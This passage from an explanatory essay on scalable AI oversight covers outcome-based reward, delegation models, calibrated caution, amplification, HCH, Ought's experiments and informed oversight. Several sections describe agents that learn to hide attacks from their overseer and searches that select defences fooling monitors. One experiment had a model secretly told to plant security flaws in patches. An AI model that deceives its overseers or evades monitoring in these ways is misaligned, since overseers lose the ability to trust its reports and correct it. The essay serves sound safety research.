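Whether the overseer rejects the action depends on how strict she is and how much help she gets. If she insists on a stated reason, she must refuse nearly every move in a tablebase. If she only has to see that a move is good, the grandmasters' results suggest that she can learn to accept some moves she would once have refused. The fourth premise is therefore true of some overseers and some actions, and the size of the loss depends on how many good actions she still cannot accept even with help.

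The fifth premise almost certainly holds in chess. AlphaZero is much stronger than its human judges, so a version limited to moves they approved of would almost certainly lose to an unrestricted version, though Schut and colleagues did not measure by how much. Outside chess, the rival developer has to know which of its agent's strange proposals are good. If it rewards every proposal that appears to work, it will also reward bad actions that resemble good ones, and its lead may be smaller than it looks. The gain from dropping the rule therefore depends on how far the rival can trust the results it sees.

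### Approving whatever turned out well

The obvious way to avoid forgoing good actions is to let the agent act and then reward it for what worked. The overseer then doesn't need to know why the pawn should move or the milk should fall. But this approach can go wrong, as Christiano's example of the man who wants protection from network attacks shows.

Suppose attackers would break into the man's network 100 times a year if he did nothing, and his monitoring detects 80% of successful attacks, so he sees 80. He rewards his agent for reducing that number. The agent can reduce it to 40 by stopping half the attacks, or by stopping none and halving the chance that he notices each one. In general, if n attacks succeed and he notices a fraction d of them, he sees n × d, and the reward depends only on that product. A very good defence will still let through a few attacks that he notices. An agent that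 reduces d to zero earns the highest possible reward because he sees no attacks, but it does nothing for his safety.

The agent's training favours whatever actions earn reward, and hiding attacks earns at least as much as preventing them. The agent can therefore learn to deceive him without any prior wish to do so. Christiano noted that the same thing could happen to someone who wants to acquire resources. The agent can earn its reward by convincing him that he has them.

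Better monitoring helps only if the man can interpret what he monitors. Christiano pointed out that someone who watches the data crossing an interface learns almost nothing, because harmful traffic can look innocuous. To interpret the traffic, the man would have to know what the agent knows about it, and then he might not need to rely on results.

AlphaZero was also trained on results, but its training did not have this problem. The rules of chess determine who has won, and the program had no way to make a loss count as a win. Results are a good guide when the agent can improve the measurement only by improving the thing measured. Many ordinary results don't meet this condition, even when nobody tampers with anything. If the grocer judges the milk order by how much she throws away, an agent that always orders too little will look excellent, and her sales records won't show the customers who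 found the shelf empty and went elsewhere.

An overseer who uses foresight can refuse a proposal to switch off the alarm, but she could still approve an action that disables it in a way she doesn't recognise.

### "Similar actions have worked before"

An overseer can also approve an action in advance because others like it have gone well. As Dai objected, people do this without AI too. How far to trust such a track record depends on how much it can prove and on how the action was found.

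Suppose the grocer's agent has made twenty strange-looking orders and all of them turned out well. If the orders are comparable and she can judge each result correctly, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such orders are bad. She would need about 300 successes in a row to get that figure down to 1%. A 1% limit may be enough for milk, where a bad order costs a few pounds, but it is far too weak for an action that would be disastrous one time in ten thousand.

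She also has to decide what counts as similar. The twenty-first order may look just like the others to her but depend on a different pattern, which the agent learned from the till records. In that case, the twenty successes are weak evidence that this order is good, and she has no way of knowing that.

The search that produced the action is a bigger difficulty. Christiano had named this kind of search as an exception to his claim that people understand their own decisions. Suppose that one in a thousand possible defences is deceptive and sets off no alarms, while every honest defence sets off at least one. A man who tries five defences has a 0.5% chance of trying one of these deceptive ones, and an agent that tries 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. If one is tried, it wins the comparison because it sets off fewer alarms than any honest defence.

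A longer track record does not correct this, because the deceptive defence will show no alarms next month either, and each further month makes it look more reliable. The man would learn more from a second attack detector that played no part in choosing the defence. But it remains an independent check only while he keeps it out of the reward. Once the agent's training also depends on it, the search will favour defences that fool both detectors.

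A very wide search is safe when it chooses between candidates by a measure that matches the real aim. The programs that built the chess tablebases searched more thoroughly than any agent in the real world could, and players trust the results because the programs worked from an exact definition of checkmate. The man has no such definition of being safe from attack.

### How much discretion to allow

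An overseer can choose something between refusing everything she cannot check and accepting everything the agent proposes. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström analysed how much freedom an employer should give an employee who knows more. They call the employer the principal and the employee the agent.

In the simplest version of the model, the right action is a number θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows θ and the principal does not. If the agent takes action a, the principal loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent's ideal action is θ + b, where b is its bias. In the grocer's case, θ could be the right amount of milk, with 0 for an empty shelf and 1 for a full one. An agent with b = 0.1 would always like to order a little too much.

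If the grocer allows no discretion, she does best to order 0.5 every day, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she allows full discretion, the agent orders θ + b every day and she loses b², which is 0.010 when b = 0.1. With a bias this small, she loses more than eight times as much by refusing to rely on the agent as by giving it full discretion.

She can do slightly better with a cap c on the order. The agent then orders θ + b up to the cap, and exactly c whenever θ is above c − b. On the days when the cap binds, the right order is on average halfway between c − b and 1, so the best cap satisfies

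c = (c − b + 1) / 2, which gives c = 1 − b.

On days when it does not bind, she still loses b². Her average loss over all days is b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.0087 for b = 0.1. For biases up to 0.5, no other way of restricting the agent's choices gives a lower average loss in this model.

| Bias b | No discretion | Full discretion | Cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
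| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.3, full discretion is already worse than none, but discretion up to a cap is still better than none. At b = 0.5 the cap is 0.5 and the agent orders exactly that amount every day, so the grocer gains nothing from its knowledge. Under the cap, unlike under Dai's rule, the grocer checks only whether an order exceeds the limit, not whether she understands it, so she accepts some orders whose reasons she will never know.

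All this depends on knowing the bias, b. Suppose she believes b is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but b is really 0.5. Her average loss is then about 0.142, which is worse than if she had never let the agent choose. Overseers of AI systems don't know the size of the bias or even its direction, and both may differ from one decision to the next. An agent trained on results might have almost no bias on questions where the overseer can see the truth and a large bias where she can't.

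The model also assumes that the principal understands her options. The grocer knows what an order of 0.9 means and that it is more than 0.8, and is unsure only which number is right. The physicists looking at a particle accelerator design, or the supervisor hearing about plasma resonances, have no such scale on which to set a limit. In most economic models of this kind, the principal also knows every action open to the agent and reasons at least as well as it does. The model therefore leaves out any harmful action she has never thought of, and the small losses in the table are no evidence that she is safe from one. She also can't lose more than 1 on any day in the table, whereas the loss from one bad decision about a computer network could far exceed the gains from all the good ones.

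### Adjusting caution to observed losses

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a way to set the level of caution without knowing the agent's bias. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, starts with a safe default action a₀, such as doing nothing or handing the decision back to a person. The agent proposes some actions and gives each a utility U(a). Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, score every proposal and the default. The penalty for a proposal, Δ(a), is the sum over the overseers of how far each one's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the default. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

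U(a) − λΔ(a)

where λ is the level of caution. When λ is 0, the agent does what it rates highest. When λ is large enough, it always takes the default.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the average loss the developer will accept and η sets the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a full violation raises λ by 0.285 and each clean action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 clean actions to undo one violation.

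Overman and Bayati proved that after t + 1 actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is a level high enough to force the default every time. If λ̄ − λ₀ is 3 and η is 0.3, the average can exceed the target by 0.11 after 100 actions, but by only 0.011 after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. It requires that the default never causes a loss, that the overseers give every other action at least a slightly different score from the default, and that the system sees the true loss after every action.

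To measure the benefit lost to this caution, Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports with tests for checking a fix. For each problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, one each at low, medium and high effort. Half the time, on average, it received a secret instruction to plant a security flaw in the high-effort patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch in ten separate calls, given the patch and four random files from the same project. The low-effort patch was the default.

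Always taking the default solved 12.0% of the 300 problems and let through no planted flaws. Always taking the high-effort patch solved 29.0%, but 55.0% of the patches it deployed carried a flaw. With a target of 5%, the method solved 14.3% of the problems and let through flawed patches on 5.0%. With a target of 25%, it solved 19.7% and let through flawed patches on 21.0%.

The guarantee held up well, with every flaw rate below its target or within a few points of it. Most of the extra capability was lost, but some of it wasn't worth having. A patch can pass the tests and still contain a planted flaw, so some of the 87 solved problems had patches with security holes.

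The overseers also added very little to the solve rate. Suppose a developer ignored them and chose patches at random, picking the high-effort patch just often enough to let through flaws on 5.0% of the problems and the low-effort patch otherwise. This would solve about 13.5% of the problems on average, only 0.8 percentage points fewer than the calibrated method. At the other targets the difference is 0.3 to 1.2 points. The rule for adjusting λ controls the rate of harm even when the overseers can barely tell good patches from bad, and Overman and Bayati found that it stayed close to its targets even with a single overseer. To accept more of the good patches, a developer would need overseers who can tell them from the flawed ones.

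Better overseers would let the system be less cautious about harmless actions. If every harmful action gets a penalty of at least κ, and no action is worth more than B above the default, then λ = B/κ is enough to exclude all the harmful ones. Overseers who react more strongly to harmful actions make κ larger, so λ can be smaller. But the penalty counts any difference from the default, whether the overseers think the proposal is better or worse. A patch that all ten of them rate far above the default receives the same penalty as one they rate equally far below it. An unusual action therefore needs a high utility to be chosen, even if the overseers like it.

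Caution reduced reward less in a second test, which used text adventures from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, where players can often gain by harming or deceiving others. In one game, the unrestricted agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, which is no real difference given the spread between runs. With a target of 5%, the reward dropped to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 the agent earned by always choosing the least harmful action. Moderate caution sacrificed little reward because ethical play often scored well in this game.

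Both tests gave the system reliable information about losses. On the software problems, Overman and Bayati knew which patches had flaws because they had arranged for the agent to plant them. The man with the network has no such knowledge. If his agent hides its attacks, the system records a loss of 0 every time and keeps lowering λ until the agent can act without restriction. Overman and Bayati showed that the method tolerates delayed losses and random errors in measuring them, but errors caused by deliberate concealment are not random. Their bound for errors of any kind grows by the largest possible error, so it rules nothing out if the agent can make a total loss look like no loss.

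They also warn that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls only an average over many actions. An organisation that builds one particle accelerator has no series of decisions to average over, and if the design is dangerous, the organisation will find out too late to adjust λ.

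## How amplification extends the overseer's reach

An overseer who can judge more proposals correctly needs less caution and forgoes fewer good actions. Christiano designed amplification to give her that ability by letting her consult copies of the AI she has already trained. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the procedure and reports the first experiments on it.

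### One round of training

A person, H, answers a question Q with help from copies of the current AI, X. She thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help, gives it to a copy of X, and reads the reply before choosing the next one. After a fixed number of these smaller questions, she writes her own answer to Q. H and the copies of X together form the amplified overseer, written Amplify(X).

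Distillation turns this slow team into a fast AI. A developer collects many questions and the team's answers, then trains X to give the same answers without helpers. H then works with copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats.

At first X answers at random, so H and X together do no better than H alone, and X learns the simple answers she can give unaided. Once it has learned those, she can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and X learns these answers next. The team stays a little ahead of X throughout. X learns what a good answer is from how H chooses her questions and weighs the replies, without any outside measure of success. It may reach the same answers by a different method from hers.

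### A thousand pages, one page at a time

Suppose physicists receive a thousand-page accelerator design, and each worker, human or AI, can read one 500-word page and write a 50-word report. Ten reports fill a page, so a worker who reads ten reports can judge ten pages she has never seen. A worker who reads ten reports, each based on ten other reports, can judge a hundred pages. In general, if each reader gets b reports and there are d layers of reports, the person at the top covers bᵈ pages.

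| Layers of reports | Pages covered, 5 reports per reader | Pages covered, 10 reports per reader | Workers needed, 10 reports per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 111 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 | 1,111 |

Thanks to distillation, the physicists do not have to employ 1,111 workers for every design. In the first round, the AI learns to report on one page of a design. In the second, a person with ten copies of the AI reports on ten pages, and the AI learns to do the same by itself. After two more rounds it can report on a thousand pages, although nobody ever worked with more than ten copies at a time.

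The person at the top still reads only 500 words out of half a million. A crucial detail must pass through three reports to reach her, so if each writer includes such details 90% of the time, she sees it 73% of the time. Mistakes also accumulate. If she needs ten correct answers and each copy is right 99% of the time, she gets all ten about 90% of the time. If the next AI is also right only about 90% of the time, the next team gets ten correct answers only about a third of the time. Asking three copies each question and taking the majority answer would cut a 1% error rate to about 0.03% if the copies erred independently, but copies of one AI are likely to make the same mistakes.

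Some flaws show up only when two pages are compared. Page 12 may say that a magnet must not move by more than a thousandth of a millimetre, and page 870 may put a pump next to it that shakes the floor. The reader of each page will report that it is fine. Someone who suspects a problem can ask which parts tolerate the least movement and which machines vibrate, and compare the two lists. If nobody thinks to ask, the helpers would have to check all 499,500 pairs of pages. The overseer's reach therefore depends on what she thinks to ask as well as on how many helpers she has.

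### HCH

Christiano calls the idealised limit of this process HCH. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, he imagines that a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the name, which is a recursive acronym.

HCH can be built up in stages. Let HCH₀ be Hugh answering alone, and let HCHₙ be Hugh answering with access to HCHₙ₋₁. HCH is the limit of these answers as n grows, if that limit exists. An AI X that had reached this limit would gain nothing from another round of amplification, because Amplify(X) would give the same answers as X.

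Christiano called HCH the best precisely specified model he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a "pretty problematic" one. Training can only approximate HCH. A comment under *Humans consulting HCH* points out that each stage needs its own training process, so reaching the limit would take infinitely many of them.

HCH also differs from giving Hugh a century to think. Given a century, he would still work on one piece of a problem at a time, but he would remember the earlier pieces, including things he had half noticed and never put into words. Each copy of Hugh in HCH starts afresh, and anything left out of the questions and answers is lost.

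### Copying the overseer or earning her approval

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines *imitative amplification* as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who answers questions with access to that model. In the approval-based version, the model proposes an answer, the person rates it with help from copies of the model, and the model learns to earn high ratings. With ten copies to help her, the grocer can write tomorrow's order for the agent to imitate or grade the order the agent has written.

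The choice between imitation and approval affects which good actions the agent forgoes. An imitator learns only orders that the grocer and her helpers would have written, but an agent trained on their approval can learn better orders, as long as they can recognise that those orders are better.

Christiano and Ought, a non-profit that tested these ideas with human participants, both moved towards approval. Christiano's reason, which Dai later summarised from an email exchange, was that imitation runs into trouble when the amplified overseer becomes more capable than the model can be. The model can no longer copy her exactly, and a close copy may be useless. If she writes a 40-step proof and the model reproduces 38 steps, it has proved nothing. A model trained on approval could earn a better rating with a shorter proof of something easier. Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify her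 answers, as a teacher does for a child, and lower the difficulty whenever the model stopped learning, but he received no reply on this point.

Ought gave four reasons for its own change in *What we do and why* (2019). First, if experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild their ability out of small steps. Second, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Third, splitting up any interesting task took an extremely large number of steps. Fourth, an agent that cannot exactly match a demonstration cannot learn from it which of its imperfect attempts is better, but it can learn this from a rating.

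William Saunders, who worked at Ought, leaned towards imitation where it was feasible, but found the approval-based version easier to test on people. He thought the approval-based version could also be safe, though he told Dai he had yet to give a fuller argument for this. This matters because an agent trained on approval searches for whatever its overseer will rate highly, including bad actions that she overrates.

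### What an expensive overseer can afford to judge

The more help an overseer uses for each judgement, the smaller the share of actions she can judge before judging takes more work than acting. That share is below one in ten if she uses ten copies for each judgement, and would be below one in a thousand if she used all 1,111 workers.

Developers can get more use out of each judgement. In the 2018 experiments, one answer from the team took between 3 and 10 calls to the AI, but the researchers trained on each answer about ten times, so amplification only roughly doubled the computing needed. They also trained a second model to predict H's choices and used it in her place for most of the work. In the approval-based version, a model that takes little computing to run can learn to predict the overseer's ratings and grade the actions she has no time for. Its predictions are likely to be worst for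 unusual actions, where her help matters most.

Occasional judging works for faults that recur. If the overseer judges one action in a hundred at random, she will soon catch an agent that is careless a tenth of the time. But she has a 99% chance of missing a single action that does all its harm at once. An organisation deciding on one accelerator can spend almost any amount of time and effort judging the design before building it, but an overseer whose agent makes thousands of changes to a network every hour cannot judge each change that thoroughly.

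Christiano set a strict limit on the total overhead, telling Yudkowsky that he thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". He was more relaxed about a tenfold slowdown in reinforcement learning when he discussed it with Dai, but there the alternative was to give up reinforcement learning altogether.

### Whether hard judgements divide into easier ones

The scheme depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues illustrated this with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The overseer could ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what might go wrong with each. A copy working on cost could ask about construction, maintenance and interest rates, and a copy working on usefulness could ask which groups of passengers each design serves badly. Someone still has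 to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth. The researchers hoped that X would learn such value judgements from the overseer along with everything else.

They argued that dividing the work among copies does not have to be efficient. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. The copies can work one after another on tasks that can't be done in parallel, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. Human organisations have all these difficulties and still often outperform individuals.

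Small gains compound, but only if distillation preserves them. If amplification improved performance by 10% each round and the new AI matched the team perfectly, performance would increase more than tenfold over 25 rounds. If the new AI fell 10% short of the team each time, it would be slightly worse than the previous AI, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

Yudkowsky doubted that the division would work at all for the hardest ideas. In 2018 he wrote a long critique of the scheme, and Christiano replied point by point. Christiano had described to him a large team of people who each work for one day and pass messages on, and none of them sees the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's room, a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules for handling the symbols. The man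 does all the work without understanding any of the conversation. Yudkowsky added that the man has no influence over the conversation either, so if the room orders dinner, the man's tastes will not affect the order.

On this view, good intentions do not help either. If kind and honest people carry out the steps of a program that none of them understands, their kindness does not affect what the program does. They may be free to depart from the rules, but they do not know when they should. Yudkowsky asked how people who start out knowing only arithmetic, and who each work for one day, in which they can learn algebra, would together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses advanced calculus. The only way he could see was for them to run the steps of some more intelligent program. That program might be searching for ways to please them, and they could not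 tell whether it was using its mathematics for good or ill.

Christiano replied that he was not claiming that a system is safe whenever its parts are. He thought an AI develops harmful aims only when some process in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that does not introduce one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still start a harmful search, and that this would leave him with the original problem. He also agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that a person with that much time would eventually reach good enough answers.

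The reply leaves open what the workers need to understand. A team could safely reach a result that no member understands, as with the chess tablebases, if some member understood why the procedure leads to good results. But the designers of an accelerator have no definition of a harmless design as exact as the definition of checkmate. If seeing the danger in a plan requires a concept that takes a month to learn, a team of workers who each have one day may miss the danger, however large the team is.

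Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

### Early experiments on dividing a task

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used five small computing problems. In one, the AI received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. To find an item's place after 40 shuffles, H asked where it would be after 20, and then where an item starting there would be after 20 more. The other four problems were to work out the value of a variable, add up the entries that matched a pattern, find which group a point in a network belonged to, and find the shortest route between two points.

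The researchers wrote a short program to serve as H. OpenAI said that a real person would have introduced complications and that it planned to use one later. The AI learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than an AI trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how H splits a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions.

The shortest-route problem supports the claim that an inefficient division of labour can still work. To choose the first step of a route, H compared X's current guess with an alternative, either another guess or a random neighbouring point, and kept whichever one X estimated was nearer the destination. This method would be very inefficient if used directly to find routes, but repeated training made X good at the task. The researchers chose problems that they knew how to divide, so the experiments did not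 test whether people can divide problems such as the transit system.

Ought (2018) tried dividing tasks this way among people. In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of seven to ten worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each participant usually saw a small part of the work for 90 seconds. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, and the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.

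In a second trial, 98 people signed up to solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, so dividing the work may not be why so few were solved. Ought found dividing up thinking "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and thought the trials had probably not reached the difficult part of the problem.

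The largest early test used whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise runs of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Each summary was usually between a fifth and a tenth as long as its source, and three layers above the passages were enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words. At every level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two attempts, and they saw only the text the model had been given. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

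For the final test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020, paid two people to read each one, and had them rate summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for more than 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

People who had not read the books had therefore trained a model to produce passable summaries of them. But scores for whole books were lower than for any of the separate steps, because errors accumulated from one step to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand in a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter and mistook this for a marriage proposal. Someone rating the next summary, built from that one, would see only the proposal and have no reason to mark the new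 summary down. Wu and colleagues also pointed to the slow growth of love or resentment, which a reader of the novel notices because she remembers all the details, but which may appear only in details too small for any chapter summary.

The team divided every book by a fixed rule and never trained a model to summarize a whole book in one step. The experiment therefore provides evidence about judging with AI help, but much less about repeated rounds of amplification and distillation.

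### Whether judging is easier than producing

Ought used Sudoku as an example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. A checker only has to look at each row, column and box, while a solver may have to try many possibilities. Similarly, people in the book project compared two summaries about three times as fast as they wrote one. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained to imitate 20,000 written summaries.

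But the rules of Sudoku list everything that can be wrong with a solution, while the judge of a program or an accelerator design has to rule out harms that nobody has listed, and hiding one may be easier than finding it. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a program that solves Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it to see whether it works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

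Perfect imitation of a person would avoid this difficulty, because it would contain no hidden extras the person would not have put there. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of the scheme, but thought that an AI capable of perfect imitation would already be dangerously powerful. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and did not rely on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some insight into the agent's thinking would detect the extra function, and that separate methods would prevent rare failures.

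Ought's later trials tested whether people with very little information can judge those with more. In 2019 a judge who could read no more than 650 characters had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review, one from an honest expert and one from an expert trying to deceive. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and another judge faced the same problem with each reply. Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. One trial, with 22 participants and 195 pieces of work, ran for over two months without reaching a verdict.

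Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design. An expert read a film review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Judges who had not read the review each estimated the probability that one step of the argument held, and the method accepted the claim only if every step passed.

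Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the argument divided into two layers, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data, and under another reasonable setting, about 40% of the claims the method accepted were false. The trial also did not show that two layers worked better than one, so it gives little support to the idea that adding layers extends the overseer's reach.

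In eight of the nine cases where judges wrongly accepted a claim, they had not noticed that part of it lacked evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world. The argument showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer had been glad about its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing. Yudkowsky's program poses the same difficulty because its judge also has to notice something nobody has pointed out.

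### Specialists and purpose-built assistants

More recent work has looked for help from sources other than copies of the agent. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) considered questions that no single expert can answer, such as a diagnosis that could fall in any of several branches of medicine. A cardiologist may not know what the patient has but may be sure that it is not heart disease. They used this partial knowledge to measure an AI's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers.

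Suppose each question has K possible answers, one in each expert's field, and exactly one is correct. A randomly chosen expert confirms or rules out the answer in his own field. When he rules it out, he is equally likely to have ruled out any of the K − 1 wrong answers. If the AI has accuracy A, it chooses the answer he ruled out with probability (1 − A)/(K − 1). Let q be the share of these questions on which it avoids that answer. Then

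A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. To match the precision of an estimate from known answers, the researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is nearly four times as many in this example, and more than twelve times as many with ten options and the same accuracy.

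Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions. They also used the estimated accuracy to choose between designs for AI agents, which improved the agents' performance. Nobody has to combine the experts' opinions into an understanding of the whole case. But the method only estimates average accuracy over many questions, so it cannot show whether a particular patient's diagnosis is right. It also needs a complete list of answers that fall neatly into separate fields. It would fail in the case of the magnet and the pump if the magnet expert and the pump expert each found nothing wrong.

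Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI, has trained AI assistants for particular oversight tasks. One describes what makes a given unit inside a neural network respond. Its training rewarded descriptions that let another model predict when the unit would be active. This assistant, a fine-tuned version of the small model Llama-8B, did better at this than the much larger GPT-4. In 2025 Transluce trained other assistants to search for inputs that make an AI system behave badly, and a separate model checked whether the behaviour was bad. These assistants found cases of self-harm, anger towards the user and support for delusions.

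An overseer with such an assistant may not have to wait until general AI systems are good enough to help her. Such assistants can also be much smaller than the most capable AI systems, and Transluce sees this as a reason to expect fewer strange behaviours from them. They do best where a finding is hard to make but easy to check. When a commenter asked about cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers, Transluce replied that it hoped complicated properties would reduce to simpler ones that an assistant can verify. This again assumes that hard judgements divide into easier ones.

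The commenter also worried that an agent trained against such an assistant would learn to deceive it as the agent became more capable. A developer can reduce this risk by using the assistant only to inspect the agent and keeping its findings out of training, but then the assistant does not help teach the agent which actions are good.

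## Knowing everything the agent knows

An overseer can be far more capable than the agent and still misjudge its work. Suppose Christiano's agent, which has to produce original art, submits a landscape that copies an obscure painting from its training data. With her helpers, the overseer paints better than the agent and knows more about art. She could catch the copy with one comparison if she knew which painting to check, but otherwise she would have to compare the landscape with every picture the agent has seen, perhaps a hundred million.

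An agent that looks up pictures in a separate memory leaves a record that the overseer can read, but an agent that has memorised them leaves no such record.

Amplification makes the overseer more capable in general, but *informed oversight* requires her to know every specific thing the agent knows that is relevant to how good an action is. If she does, she can approve every action the agent has reason to think is good and reject every action it has reason to think is bad, without having to judge them by their results.

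### When more evidence is enough

In a 2016 essay on adequate oversight, Christiano considered the ideal case, in which both parties reason perfectly. Let U(a) be how good action a really is. The agent has evidence A. The overseer has evidence O, which includes all of A and more besides, and both start from the same prior beliefs. She rewards each action with her best estimate of its value,

R(a) = E[U(a) | O].

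The agent does not have all of O, so it cannot be sure what reward she will give. It takes the action with the highest expected reward given A. By a standard rule of probability, the law of iterated expectations,

E[ E[U(a) | O] | A ] = E[U(a) | A].

The left side is the reward the agent expects, and the right side is its own best estimate of how good the action is. The two are equal for every action, so an agent that maximises reward makes the same choices it would make if it maximised U.

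For example, suppose that cutting the milk order is worth £20 if the school across the road is closed on Thursday and costs £10 if it is open. The agent puts the chance of closure at 30%, while the grocer knows from a letter the school sent her whether it will be closed. The agent's estimate of the cut's value is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10, or −£1. The reward it expects is also −1, because it sees a 30% chance that she will give it 20 and a 70% chance of −10. It therefore does not propose the cut, which is the right decision given what it knows.

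Suppose the agent has learned of the closure but the grocer has not. She still puts the chance at 30%, so she values the cut at −£1. The agent predicts this and leaves the order unchanged, so she forgoes £20. If the agent had learned of something that made a popular order harmful, she would still have rewarded it.

Real overseers have this problem even when they have all the evidence, because they have not drawn every conclusion from it. Suppose a million arguments bear on next month's orders. The agent has found 100 of them, and the overseer, who thinks ten times as hard, has found 1,000. If each found theirs at random, she has a one in a thousand chance of having found any particular one of the agent's arguments, and about a 90% chance of having found none of them. She is much better informed than the agent overall, but she probably does not know any of the arguments it found.

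The agent's proposals also depend on those 100 arguments. If one of them shows that a certain order will look better to her than it is, training favours that order. Christiano concluded that a limited agent tends to select the actions for which it has found an argument that the overseer has not. If she could see which 100 arguments the agent had found, she could check them with a tenth of the effort she has already spent. Christiano therefore hoped to give her some access to the agent's thinking as well as greater intelligence.

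### A puzzle about strings

Arbital's *Informed oversight* reduces the problem to an abstract task in which the agent has to produce a string of 0s and 1s. The task uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. One example is SHA-256, which people use to fingerprint computer files. It turns any input into a string of 256 bits.

In one version, a string is good if it is the output of the function for some input that begins with 111. The agent can pick any continuation, such as 100 random bits, put 111 in front and compute the function once. The overseer sees only the output. To find the input, she might have to try 2¹⁰⁰ continuations, or about 10³⁰, which would take about 40 million years at a million billion tries a second. But if the agent shows her its input, she can confirm that the string is good by computing the function once.

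The harder version reverses the goal, so that a string is bad if it was computed from an input beginning with 111. An honest agent can produce its string by tossing a coin 256 times. If 100 bits follow the 111, the chance that this string is bad by accident is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. A dishonest agent picks an input beginning with 111, computes the output and says nothing about the input. The two strings look alike, and this time the honest agent has no input to show. The overseer has to give both the same reward, so training gives the agent no reason to be honest, and any small advantage in producing bad strings will lead the agent to produce them.

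A comment on the Arbital page points out that the agent can prove a string is good in the first version, while in the second a short proof exists only if the string is bad. In the second version, the overseer therefore needs an argument that the agent has an incentive to withhold. The same problem arises with a picture of a cat that may contain a hidden message, and with the copied landscape.

The overseer could require the agent to generate its string by a provably random procedure. This works for strings but not for landscapes or milk orders, where nobody wants a random answer.

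In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed making the penalty for a forbidden action large enough to compensate for how seldom the overseer will catch it. Suppose she compares the landscape with one picture chosen at random from a million. If the agent copied one of them, she has a one in a million chance of picking the original, so she multiplies the penalty by a million. The expected penalty for copying is then the same as if she always caught it and applied the usual penalty.

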